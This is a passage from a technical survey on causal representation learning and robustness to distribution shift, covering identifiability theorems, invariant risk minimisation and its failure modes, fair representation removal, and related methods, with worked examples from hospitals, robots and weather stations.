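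To see why u helps, let size and brightness be independent normal variables that both have variance 1 in the morning, and let the variance of size rise to 4 in the afternoon. The covariance of the rotated coordinates is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in the morning and 1.5 in the afternoon. The learner can therefore reject the rotated coordinates because they are not independent given the time of day.

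To rule out every other wrong answer, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u that affect the n factors in sufficiently different ways. Specifically, the 2n differences w(c, u_j) − w(c, u₀) must be linearly independent, where the vector w(c, u_j) contains the first and second derivatives of every qᵢ with respect to its factor when u = u_j. Two factors therefore require five values of u, and ten factors require 21. Age could supply that many, but the diagnosis in the hospital example has only two values, so it does not meet the requirement even though the shadow and the scanner are independent given the diagnosis.

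The learning method trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. The network's output must be a sum of terms ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), so that each feature hᵢ interacts with u separately. With infinite data and a flexible enough network, each hᵢ becomes an invertible function of exactly one factor. The order of the factors and the scale of each one, which may be stretched nonlinearly, remain unknown. If u acts too simply, as in the example where only variances change, the condition on variety fails and an unknown linear mixture also remains, which a further step such as linear ICA has to remove.

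*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the VAE. It replaces the VAE's fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z|u) whose coordinates are independent given u, and proves that this identifies the latent variables up to very simple transformations. This version also allows for noise and for data with more dimensions than factors.

### Pairs that differ in few factors

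*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some of their factors, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm in which only some joints have moved. The method does not need labels showing which joints moved.

The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible generator. It also assumes that exactly k factors change in each pair and that the learner knows k. The set of unchanged factors varies at random, and for every factor there must be some chance that it is the only unchanged factor two pairs have in common. For example, if some pairs keep size and colour while others keep size and position, size is the only factor that both keep. If size and colour always changed together, the learner could not use the pairs to separate them.

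When brightness rises by 2 and size stays the same, the coordinates of the disentangled code change by 0 and 2, while those of the rotated code change by 1.41 and −1.41. A learner that knows only one factor changed (k = 1) can reject the rotated code here too, because both of its coordinates changed. With unlimited data, every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled, up to the order of the coordinates and a separate transformation of each.

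In practice k is usually unknown and varies between pairs. The 2020 paper's algorithm is a version of the β-VAE. For each coordinate, it measures the divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. If this divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences across coordinates, the algorithm treats the coordinate as unchanged and makes both images share one value for it. This rule always finds the right k if the encoder is already disentangled, so the guarantee can apply late in training but not at the start, when the encoder is not yet disentangled.

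Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* what guarantees are possible when pairs of images match on a factor or someone has ranked them by it. Those methods need annotations of how the two images are related, whereas the 2020 theorem needs only k. The theorem assumes independent factors, so it does not cover the correlated factors that Träuble and colleagues studied.

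### Augmentations

One can also make the pairs by augmenting an image, which means changing it deliberately, for example by recolouring it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) divides the factors into content, which the augmentations preserve, and style, which they may change. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) summarise the result, which is that such pairs identify the content if the augmentations vary the style enough. Content may influence style, so the factors need not be independent.

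The encoder learns to give both versions of an image the same code while keeping as much information as it can. Suppose the content consists of size and position. The code is then h(size, position) for some unknown smooth, invertible function h. It contains all the information about the content and none about the style, but it may mix size with position. Researchers call this block identifiability because the method recovers the content factors as a group, not individually.

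The choice of augmentation determines what counts as style. Recolouring the printed objects would remove colour from the code, but whoever chooses this augmentation must already know that colour doesn't matter for grasping. For the X-rays, the augmentation would have to change the marks left by the portable scanner without changing how the lung appears.

### Interventions and several environments

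*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) covers factors that cause one another, such as altitude and temperature, which the theorems on auxiliary variables and natural pairs do not. The learner gets one dataset from each of several environments. The environments share a generator and a causal model, except that in each one an intervention has replaced one mechanism. The learner is told the number of causal variables but not which mechanism was replaced.

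The interventions have to be perfect, meaning that they cut a variable off from its causes. Suppose temperature equals a decreasing function of altitude plus a local deviation. If the environments changed only the distribution of the deviations, the pair (altitude, deviation) would explain the data as well as (altitude, temperature), and would look simpler because its two parts are independent. But if someone heated the stations to temperatures chosen without regard to altitude, temperature would become independent of altitude and the deviation would become dependent on it, so the two pairs could be told apart.

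For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the original data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, unless the original and altered mechanisms match in a finely tuned way. For any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, so twenty environments are enough for ten variables. The learner then recovers each variable up to a separate transformation, and the causal graph up to a relabelling of its variables. The strength of the variables' influence on one another is the same in all the remaining solutions.

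Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, require at most one intervention per hidden variable and do not assume that the number of hidden variables is known. But their main aim is to recover the graph among the hidden variables, which does not by itself provide an encoder that maps observations to those variables.

Naturally occurring environments seldom resemble perfect interventions. For example, a second hospital that prefers the portable scanner for healthy patients changes how the scanner depends on the diagnosis, whereas assigning scanners by coin toss would remove the dependence. Environments may also differ in many mechanisms at once, but von Kügelgen and colleagues assume one change per environment, motivated by the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The third premise of the robustness argument therefore partly depends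 on the second. If shifts are not sparse, they are harder to adapt to and do not provide the evidence needed to find the factors under this theorem.

### One principle behind several routes

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) argues that many of these theorems have the same form. In each case, the researcher knows that some property of a group of factors stays the same across certain observations or datasets. Part of the encoder's code must then show the same invariance and keep all the information about the group.

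| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Pairs or augmented views | The values of the shared factors |
| Datasets with an intervention on one variable | The distribution of the variables that it does not affect |
| Videos with actions | How the untouched factors depend on the previous frame |
| Several prediction tasks | The set of factors that the tasks share |
| Several domains with one task | The error of the best predictor that uses the relevant factors |

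Yao and colleagues' main theorem is that an encoder satisfying both constraints recovers every invariant group of factors, up to mixing within the group. If there are enough different invariances to put each factor in its own group, the code is disentangled. They list 30 earlier results as special cases, but these do not directly include the proofs based on auxiliary variables.

An invariance is useful only if adding a factor from outside the group breaks it. In the hospital example, an unchanged distribution fails this condition. Each hospital uses the portable scanner for half its patients, so the distribution of s on its own is the same at both, as is that of c. A learner that looks for coordinates with an unchanged distribution therefore cannot tell the scanner from the shadow. It would also have to look at the diagnoses, because only the relation between scanner and illness has changed.

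Yao and colleagues also tested whether the invariance has to come from a genuine intervention. They simulated three variables, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and passed them through a nonlinear mixing function. They then gave z₂ a new distribution but kept z₃ dependent on the old value of z₂, a change that no causal model could produce. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and the part of the code trained to be invariant predicted them well, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for z₂. It therefore seems that invariance can identify variables even when it doesn't come from a genuine intervention. Learning the causal graph is a different task that often does require causal assumptions, so a method can recover the right variables without showing that they cause anything.

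In the second experiment, a model had to detect grooming in videos of ants so that researchers could estimate the effect of a chemical. Penalising differences in error between videos reduced the bias in the estimate from 100 to 20 per cent of the true effect in one setting, although too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. This result is useful in practice but is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows the true factors of those videos.

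Yao and colleagues derive a result in which one imperfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the factors, while von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that imperfect interventions are generally insufficient. Both can be right only if the conditions of Yao and colleagues' newer result exclude cases like the one above, where the environments change only the local deviations in temperature.

### Recovering the group that changes

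The invariance principle identifies the factors that stay the same. According to Yao and colleagues, the factors that vary are generally not identifiable unless they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder preserves all the information in the input. Acartürk and colleagues prove a complementary result, that the learner recovers the group of variables the interventions affect even if the interventions are imperfect, change several variables at once, and have unknown targets.

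One method uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p(c). When an intervention replaces the mechanism of one variable, the score changes only in the entries for that variable and its direct causes. A learner can estimate these changes from the data and look for a representation in which they are confined to a few coordinates.

The theorem has two main conditions. The affected group must contain all the direct causes of its members, and the score differences from all the environments together must span as many dimensions as the group has variables. In the weather example, moving from Austria to Switzerland changes only the distribution of altitude, which has no causes in the model, so altitude alone meets the first condition. A thermometer fault changes how the readings depend on altitude. The theorem does not apply in that case, because altitude is a direct cause of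 the readings but is outside the affected group.

Acartürk and colleagues tested their approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. In one experiment, which met the older, stricter assumptions, they tried to recover each joint angle without labels. Their errors were lower for all six joints than those of RoboPEPP, a supervised method, when RoboPEPP was trained with labels for 1 per cent of the data. With labels for 5 per cent, RoboPEPP was better on four of the six, and with all the labels its errors were far smaller. The comparison slightly favours the unlabelled method because the evaluation used 1,000 further samples to fit the scale and offset of each coordinate.

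The other experiment used videos and deliberately broke the new theorem's assumptions. Successive frames depended on one another, the other joints moved a little along with the target joint, and the code had more coordinates than there were joints. With a 32-dimensional code, the coordinates reserved for the affected group explained 61 per cent of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23 per cent without the score penalty. The penalty therefore concentrated the information in those coordinates, but the whole code explained less with it (67 per cent) than without it (77 per cent). Only the joint angles varied in these simulations, so it is still unknown whether the method would keep them separate from a changing background or changing light.

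### What the theorems leave out

Identifiability is about what one could infer from the complete distribution of the data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) therefore restates Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem under the label "infinite-sample identifiability". *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither Hyvärinen and colleagues' method nor the VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues had a finite-sample guarantee.

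A smaller change in the distribution can take far more data to detect. In the example with morning and afternoon images, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 in the afternoon, which a dozen images may be enough to detect. If the variance of size had risen only from 1 to 1.1, the correlation would be about 0.05, and about 1,800 afternoon images would be needed for it to exceed twice its standard error. With infinite data, the two cases are equally easy. Real learners also have to estimate the encoder itself and rule out far more than one rotation.

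The assumptions about the model can also be wrong. Most of these theorems require an invertible generator, but when one object hides another, the image loses information needed to recover the factors. Acartürk and colleagues filmed each pose of the arm from two angles to avoid this. Several results assume that the number of factors is known, and the theorem about natural pairs assumes that the factors are continuous. Yao and colleagues leave discrete variables to future work. This is a serious omission for the robot's gripper because the core feature, shape, is discrete.

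Even if a theorem's assumptions hold, training may not find the solution it describes. The theorem about pairs applies to models that match the data distribution exactly, and Locatello, Poole and their co-authors acknowledge that a trained VAE will not. The block theorem requires perfect reconstruction. In the robot videos, the method learned its code from compressed images that could explain only 77 per cent of the variance in the joint angles, so much of the information lost about the angles was lost before any disentangling.

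For distribution shift, the most important limit is the range of the training data. Suppose an encoder satisfies zᵢ = φᵢ(cᵢ) for every image that can occur in training. The equation still holds if a shift only changes how often those images occur, so exact recovery would carry over to such shifts, including many correlation shifts. But without further assumptions about the generator or the encoder, the theorems do not determine the code for factor values outside the training range, or for combinations of factors that never occur in training. Yao and colleagues similarly note that several existing methods can handle new values of variables that interventions changed in training, but that interventions on other variables are much harder to handle.

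Approximate recovery is less reliable, even within the training range. In the earlier example of a correlation shift, red cubes and blue cylinders rose from 10 per cent of the images in training to 50 per cent after the shift. An encoder that misread all of these images and no others would see its error rate rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

### When partial recovery is enough

A defender of the argument can reply that few tasks require each factor to have its own coordinate. The gripper needs shape and size, and the code can mix these two with little effect as long as colour is kept separate. Someone repairing the hospital's model could set the weights of a whole block of coordinates to zero as easily as the weight of one. The weak claim, that disentangled models are easier to repair, therefore requires only that the features to keep be separate from the features to drop. This seems to be the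 best reply to the impossibility theorem, since results about recovering blocks of factors hold under weaker assumptions than results about recovering single factors.

Sometimes the measurements suggest the blocks. *Position* (2026), which argues that scientists should prioritise identifying structure, considers measurements that fall into groups, each depending on one block of hidden variables. Blood tests might be one group and X-rays another. Under further assumptions, one can identify the grouping up to the names of the blocks and an unknown transformation within each.

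The reply has two limits. The unknown transformation within a block can be strongly nonlinear, so a linear head may be unable to use the factors in it, and a more flexible head may need more labelled data. The blocks must also fit the task, but they depend on which factors the augmentations, interventions or environments happened to change. If a new hospital has both a different scanner policy and a different mix of lung diseases, the shadow and the scanner may end up in the same block. Deleting that block to remove the scanner's influence would also remove the shadow.

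## Theory: when a representation guarantees accuracy after a shift

Recovering the factors does not by itself determine how well a model will predict after a shift. In the hospital example, the head received each factor in its own coordinate and still relied on the scanner. A guarantee about test error needs a further condition on the code or the head, and the guarantee must specify which shifts it covers.

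### Features with a stable relation to the label

One such condition is that the features predict the label in the same way in every environment. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, searches a list of measured variables for sets S that satisfy

P_e(Y | X_S) = P_e′(Y | X_S) for every pair of environments e and e′.

Suppose the label is the temperature at a weather station, the candidate variables are altitude and snow depth, and the environments are Austria and Switzerland. Temperature depends on altitude in the same way in both countries, so altitude passes. If the two countries clear snow from their stations at different rates, snow depth fails, both alone and together with altitude. The empty set also fails, because average temperatures differ between the countries. The method keeps only the variables that belong to every passing set, which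 here is just altitude.

If no environment changes the label's mechanism and there are no hidden confounders, the set of all direct causes passes the test. The method keeps only variables that belong to every passing set, so apart from testing errors it keeps only direct causes, though it may miss some. For example, if altitude alone and air pressure alone each passed, the two sets would share no variable and the method would return nothing.

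The same prediction head is best for an invariant code in every environment, provided the training data cover the codes that occur there. The head's error can still rise, because a new environment may contain more cases that are hard to predict.

Invariant causal prediction needs variables that somebody has already named and measured. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns features from raw inputs. It looks for an encoder φ and a head w that

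minimise Σₑ Eₑ[L(Y, w(φ(X)))]
subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ Eₑ[L(Y, w̄(φ(X)))] for every training environment e,

where L is the loss and Eₑ is the average over environment e. The constraint requires a single head to be the best possible one for this code in all the training environments at once. A code that included the scanner would violate it, because the best weight for the scanner differs between the two hospitals.

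Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that IRM can fail when there are too few environments. For example, suppose a model screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels in the eye. Half the patients are ill, and visible damage matches the diagnosis for 80 per cent of patients at every clinic. Room lighting matches it for 90 per cent at clinic A and 70 per cent at clinic B, while eye-drop use matches it for 70 per cent at A and 90 per cent at B. Visible damage, lighting and eye-drop use are independent given the diagnosis.

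Lighting and eye drops each relate to the diagnosis differently at the two clinics, but the number of these signs that point to disease has the same relation to it at both. For an ill patient, this count is two with probability 0.63, one with probability 0.34 and zero with probability 0.03. A code consisting of visible damage and the count therefore satisfies IRM's invariance condition. IRM selects this code over visible damage alone because the code gives the right diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients instead of 80. At a new clinic where lighting and eye drops each match the diagnosis for only 10 per cent of patients, the model would be right for 15 per cent. Adding a third training clinic where each sign matches for 90 per cent would have ruled the count out, because both signs would point to disease in 81 per cent of ill patients there, compared with 63 per cent at the first two.

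### Which invariance fits which causal structure

Even with plenty of environments, IRM may impose the wrong condition. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) compares the kinds of invariance that researchers have tried to enforce. Its main example is a real retinopathy model whose performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand.

Wang and Veitch assume that hidden spurious factors Z, such as lighting, affect the image but not the label, and that a hidden common cause U links Z to the label. For instance, staff may leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. They also assume that environments differ only in the distribution of U. They prove that every problem of this kind has one of three causal structures, and that a representation unaffected by Z satisfies a different condition in each.

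| Causal structure | Example | Condition on the code φ(X) | What a head trained on a code unaffected by Z can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the stable features | Retinopathy from photographs | Same distribution in every environment, given the label | Error changes only through the label frequencies |
| Confounded descendant: the stable features cause the label, and U affects the label only through them | Disease from a set of medical tests | Same relation from code to label in every environment | The same head is best everywhere |
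| Confounded outcome: U affects the label directly | Whether readers find a product review helpful | Same overall distribution in every environment | No guarantee without further assumptions |

The conditions can contradict one another. Suppose damaged vessels are visible in 80 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones at every clinic. The distribution of this feature given the diagnosis is then the same everywhere. But a patient with visible damage has an 80 per cent chance of being ill at a clinic where half the patients are ill, and a 50 per cent chance at one where a fifth are. IRM would therefore reject the feature, even though a doctor would want the model to use it.

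In anti-causal problems, usually no code satisfies IRM's constraint. Even a code that ignores the image fails, because the best constant prediction depends on how common the disease is in each environment. Wang and Veitch show that weighting the examples so that label frequencies match across environments fixes this. Many people who use IRM already weight their examples this way, often without reporting it. The best-known demonstration of IRM, on coloured digits, is anti-causal, and IRM failed on a simplified version when Wang and Veitch let the label frequencies differ.

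For anti-causal problems, they give the error in a new environment e′ as

Eₑ[(P_e′(Y) / P_e(Y)) · L(Y, w(φ(X)))].

If the share of ill patients falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so an error rate of 10 per cent can rise to at most 16 per cent. This guarantee assumes that the code is unaffected by Z. The conditions in the table are necessary for this but generally not sufficient, so a code can pass the right test and still depend on the lighting.

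Data augmentation gives a stronger result. Training finds the best predictor that ignores Z, whatever the causal structure, if the augmentations produce every possible effect of Z without altering the stable features, and if all versions of an image must have the same code. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that a complete set of such augmentations is generally impossible because Z is unknown. They also leave open how often real shifts have the form they assume.

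### Can a model find the right invariance itself?

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, claim that a learner can identify the causal structure while it trains. Their method, SaCRL, measures how strongly the code violates each of the three conditions, which gives violations V₁, V₂ and V₃. It then minimises

maxₑ Rₑ + λ Σₖ αₖVₖ, with αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ),

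where Rₑ is the prediction error in environment e. The weights αₖ concentrate the penalty on the condition that the code comes closest to satisfying. The reasoning is that a code can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information.

The evidence that SaCRL can identify the structure of simulated data is good, but the evidence that it improves robustness is weaker. With 5,000 samples it chose the correct structure in at least 95 per cent of runs, and on five benchmarks derived from published causal networks it did so in 75 to 95 per cent. On coloured digits, it chose the anti-causal structure in 92 per cent of runs, but its accuracy after the shift was only 45.2 per cent. That was better than the 27.2 per cent from ordinary training, but random guessing between the two classes would get about 50. Another method, CIRCE,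 enforced the correct condition from the start and got 10.3 per cent, roughly what a classifier using only colour would get. Choosing the right condition evidently did not stop either network from using colour.

Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty strength using accuracy on the test domain, which would not be available for an unknown shift. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their tests rejected all three conditions for every choice of training domains. They therefore describe the selected structure as the closest of the three, not as the true one.

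### Necessary and sufficient features

Comparing environments is an indirect way to find out whether a feature is spurious. A more direct way is to ask what would happen to the label if someone changed the feature. Wang and Jordan define non-spuriousness through necessity and sufficiency. For a feature with value z, an alternative value z′ and a label y, the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient is

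P(Y(z) = y and Y(z′) ≠ y),

where Y(z) is the label that would result from setting the feature to z.

The robot's gripper can hold cylinders but not cubes. This probability is therefore 1 for shape, because turning a cube into a cylinder would make it graspable, and turning it back would make it ungraspable again. The probability is 0 for colour, because painting a cube red would not help the gripper hold it, however well redness predicts success in the training data.

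The definition concerns two outcomes for the same object, of which we can observe only one. If becoming a cylinder never makes an object harder to hold, the probability equals the difference between the success rates under the two interventions, which an experiment can measure. Ordinary training data are not enough to estimate it when hidden causes affect both the feature and the label. If the label is the disease itself, the core feature scores 0, because erasing damaged vessels from a photograph does not change whether the patient has the disease. One would have to define the label as a doctor's reading of the photograph.

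### When matching domains or removing information backfires

A common way to make a code invariant is to train the encoder until its codes have the same distribution in the source domain, where labels are available, and the target domain. In Wang and Veitch's scheme, this method suits only confounded outcomes. Zhao and colleagues explained in 2019 why it can raise the error in the target domain.

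Suppose 50 per cent of patients are ill in the source clinic and 20 per cent in the target clinic. If the codes have the same distribution at both clinics, any head predicts illness for the same share q of patients at both. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| at the source and |q − 0.2| at the target, so the two error rates sum to at least 30 per cent. A head that is perfect at the source must therefore be wrong for at least 30 per cent of patients at the target, even if an encoder that did not match the distributions would have allowed perfect accuracy at both.

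Matching the distributions can fail even when label frequencies are equal. If half the patients are ill at each clinic, an encoder could give ill source patients the same code as healthy target patients, and healthy source patients the same code as ill target patients. The distributions would match and the source error would be zero, but every prediction at the target would be wrong. Without labels from the target, the matching objective cannot detect this error.

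Fair representation learning raises a similar issue because it removes information about a sensitive attribute, such as race, from the code. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask when it can do this without losing accuracy. They divide an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the surrounding pigmentation.

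They call the removal effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute and the new code does not. They call it harmless if, on the test data, the new code is as informative about the label as the whole input. They prove that removal cannot be both when the training and test data have the same distribution. If an attribute such as pigmentation adds nothing to the prediction, an ideal model ignores it anyway, so there is nothing to remove. If it does add something, removing it loses information useful at test time.

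Removal can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the attribute helps prediction in training and stops helping after the shift. This might happen if the groups differ in how common the disease is, how it looks or how doctors label it, and the difference later disappears. The theorem assumes an ideal model with unlimited data, and it does not show that removal will help after any particular shift.

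Jones and colleagues' criterion for harmlessness requires more than an improvement in accuracy. Dropping the scanner raised accuracy at the second hospital but did not meet their criterion, because the scanner was still informative there, although it indicated the opposite of what it had before.

### Conditional independence for correlated attributes

Researchers often try to disentangle a representation by making its parts statistically independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows why this fails when the attributes are correlated, even if every training example is fully labeled.

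A code can be divided into two parts, z₁ and z₂, each with its own linear head that predicts one attribute, s₁ from z₁ and s₂ from z₂. If the attributes are correlated, minimising the mutual information I(z₁; z₂) conflicts with accurate prediction. The mutual information is zero exactly when the two parts are independent, and if z₁ determined s₁ and z₂ determined s₂, independent parts would imply independent attributes. So if the parts are independent but the attributes are correlated, at least one part must lack some information about its own attribute.

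They propose requiring independence only once an attribute is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

Suppose s₁ is whether a person in a photograph is smiling and s₂ is the person's gender, and most of the men in the data are smiling. The part of the representation that encodes smiling will inevitably carry some information about gender. The new condition permits this, but requires that among people who are all smiling, this part reveal nothing more about the part that encodes gender. This prevents gender from being used as additional evidence for a smile.

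#### A linear example

Funke and colleagues first analyze a case they can solve exactly. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model receives each with added noise, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂. Their results correspond to noise with a tenth of each attribute's variance. After the shift, the attributes are uncorrelated.

| Training objective | Estimate of s₁ | Variance explained in training | Variance explained after the shift |
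|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also independent parts | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also conditionally independent parts | x₁, up to scale | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only on prediction error uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁. This helps slightly while the correlation lasts but causes errors when it disappears. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, the model's accuracy would be 83.3 per cent by the same formulas. Forcing the parts to be independent is much worse, because the model then has to subtract a large amount of x₂ from its estimate. Conditional independence lowers training accuracy by one percentage point but keeps accuracy constant for any correlation.

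#### Digits and faces

For images, Funke and colleagues enforce conditional independence with a second network, the discriminator. They take examples with the same value of one attribute and shuffle the rest of the code between them. They train the discriminator to distinguish the shuffled codes from the originals, and they train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the parts of the code are conditionally independent.

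They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with parts of the image covered. The two digits usually matched in training, while the test sets ranged from pairs that always matched to pairs that never did. Models trained on prediction error alone, or with the penalty on unconditional mutual information, lost accuracy as the correlation changed, while the conditional method was more consistent. They covered parts of the digits because the model trained on prediction error alone already did well when there was little noise.

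The other experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and varied the correlation between being male and smiling from 0 to 0.8 across training sets. The conditional method helped most at medium to high correlations and did no harm at low ones. The ordinary model failed to recognise 49 per cent of non-smiling men, a rare group in training, compared with 25 per cent for the conditional method. The unconditional penalty appeared to work well when the correlation reversed, but the model trained with it did poorly on data like the training set. The conditional method also kept its advantage when many labels were missing.

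This is some of the most direct support for the link between disentanglement and robustness, with two qualifications. First, Funke and colleagues propose accuracy under correlation shift as a measure of disentanglement, which makes the link true by definition. Their finding that the conditional method also improved standard disentanglement scores on uncorrelated data is more informative. Second, each of their heads receives only the part of the code meant for its attribute, a restriction that the hospital's head did not have. Without it, a head could recombine the parts and use the correlation again.

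The method needs attribute labels and works only for discrete attributes. It also requires more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. Someone must decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. Funke and colleagues suggest that methods like IRM might eventually identify these correlations, though those methods would need data from several environments.

### Sparse heads across many tasks

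Disentanglement may also help by reducing the number of features a head needs. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) and Fumero and colleagues (2023) linked disentanglement to generalisation through sparse heads trained on many tasks. If each task depends on only a few factors, a disentangled code lets every head set most of its weights to zero.

Suppose one task is to predict an object's size s and another is to predict its brightness b. With the code (s, b), each task's head needs one weight of 1, so the absolute weights sum to 2. Rotating the code by 45 degrees means each head needs two weights of about 0.71, which raises the sum to about 2.83. A penalty on this sum therefore favours the disentangled code, even though a single unlabelled dataset would not be enough to tell the two codes apart.

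The penalty selects the disentangled code only if the tasks are sufficiently varied. If the only tasks were to predict s + b and s − b, the disentangled code would need a total weight of 4 and the rotated code 2.83, so the penalty would select the rotated code.

Once the code is disentangled, a new task may need fewer labels. If the task depends on 3 of 100 factors, sparse regression needs roughly a constant times 3 × ln 100 (about 14) examples, while ordinary regression needs at least 100 to determine all the weights. This supports the weak claim that disentangled models are easier to adapt, but does not guarantee accuracy after a shift. The sparse head at the first hospital kept the scanner factor and dropped the shadow factor. Adding more tasks from that hospital might not change this, since the scanner could predict several diseases equally well.

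### Training with interventional data

Interventions help identify which dependencies will disappear after a shift. If A causes B and someone sets B regardless of A, the two become independent. RepLIn, the training method from *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, therefore penalizes dependence between the representations of A and B only on interventional examples. Because the model could reduce this penalty by learning irrelevant features, another term rewards each representation for depending on its own variable on all examples.

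The paper's theory covers a linear case in which B is w times A, the model receives noisy measurements of both, and a fraction β of the training data comes from interventions on B. Ordinary training gives B a nonzero weight when predicting A, unless all the data are interventional or the measurement of A has no noise. Minimising the dependence between the representations leaves two useful solutions. Either each representation uses its own variable, or they are swapped and the model predicts A from B and B from A. The representations are equally independent in both solutions, so only prediction error can distinguish them.

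The correct solution is guaranteed to have the lower training error if

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w| and β ≥ min(ρ_A² / (2ρ_B² + ρ_A²), ρ_U² / (w_A² w² ρ_A²)).

Here ρ_A², ρ_B² and ρ_U² are the mean squares of A, of B after the intervention, and of the noise in the measurement of A, and w_A is how strongly A appears in that measurement. If all of these and w equal 1, the conditions require a third of the data to be interventional. If w is 2, the first condition alone requires half. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less interventional data.

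In a simulation with two binary variables and a nonlinear boundary, the version of RepLIn that samples interventional examples more often was more accurate under intervention than the best alternative. Its accuracy was 88.5 per cent against 80.1 per cent when half the data were interventional, and 78.4 per cent against 73.9 per cent when 1 per cent were. Several alternatives beat the basic version of RepLIn when interventional data were scarce.

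The results for RepLIn were less favourable in a larger simulation with five variables. When half the data were interventional, it raised accuracy in predicting one variable from 79.7 to 95.4 per cent. When only 10 per cent were interventional, it was slightly worse than ordinary training with the same resampling in five of six comparisons. In the tests on real face images and online comments, the researchers had created the causal links by choosing which examples to include.

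RepLIn requires knowing which examples are interventional, which variable the intervention changed and what that variable's direct causes are. Data from two hospitals with different practices does not provide this information by itself. The link between dependence and lost accuracy is also imperfect, since some models in the first simulation had strongly dependent representations but lost little accuracy.

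### Guarantees for shifts of limited size

IRM is designed to protect against arbitrarily large changes, so it can discard features that would help under realistic ones. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) instead give a guarantee for shifts up to a chosen size. They describe it as the first such guarantee from a causality-based method for nonlinear data.

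They assume that an unknown nonlinear function turns the input into hidden variables, and that these variables and the label follow a linear causal model. Each environment adds a random disturbance to this model. One training environment, numbered 0, has no disturbance. After learning the representation, the method fits a linear head that minimises

R₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀),

where Rₑ is the mean squared error in environment e and the weights ωₑ sum to 1. With γ = 0 only the undisturbed environment counts, and with γ = 1 the objective is the weighted average error. Larger values put more emphasis on errors that the disturbances cause.

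The objective equals the worst error over all new disturbances v that satisfy

E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ Σₑ ωₑE[δₑδₑᵀ],

where δₑ is the disturbance in training environment e, and ≼ means that the mean square of v is no larger than the right-hand side in any direction. If the training disturbances of a variable have a mean square of 1, then γ = 4 covers new ones with a mean square of up to 4, which are typically twice as large. But if the training environments never disturbed a variable, the bound for that variable is zero whatever γ is. The model may then have no protection against, say, a change of camera, however many changes in lighting it has seen.

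No other predictor with finite mean square, linear or not, has a lower worst-case error over this set if the noise and the disturbances also have elliptical distributions (a family that includes the normal distribution) and the average effect of the new disturbance on the label passes through the hidden variables. The predictor's worst-case error may still be large.

Sola and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to recover the hidden variables only up to an invertible linear map and a constant. The representation doesn't have to be disentangled. It may mix all the hidden variables, because a linear head can compensate for the mixing.

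Sola and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two hidden variables and five training environments. It did better than both IRM and ordinary training, and its performance did not drop markedly when the test data violated the assumption of elliptical distributions. They also tested it on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training data contained interventions on these ten genes, and the test data contained interventions on different genes. They report generally lower errors than with IRM or ordinary training, especially for larger γ, with little further change above γ = 10. This is encouraging evidence for the method but a weak test of the theorem, because it is unknown whether the guarantee covers the new interventions.

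## Controlled experiments on images with known factors

Researchers rarely know the hidden variables behind real data such as gene activity. With computer-generated images, they know every factor, so they can measure disentanglement directly and choose exactly how the test images differ from the training images.

### The datasets

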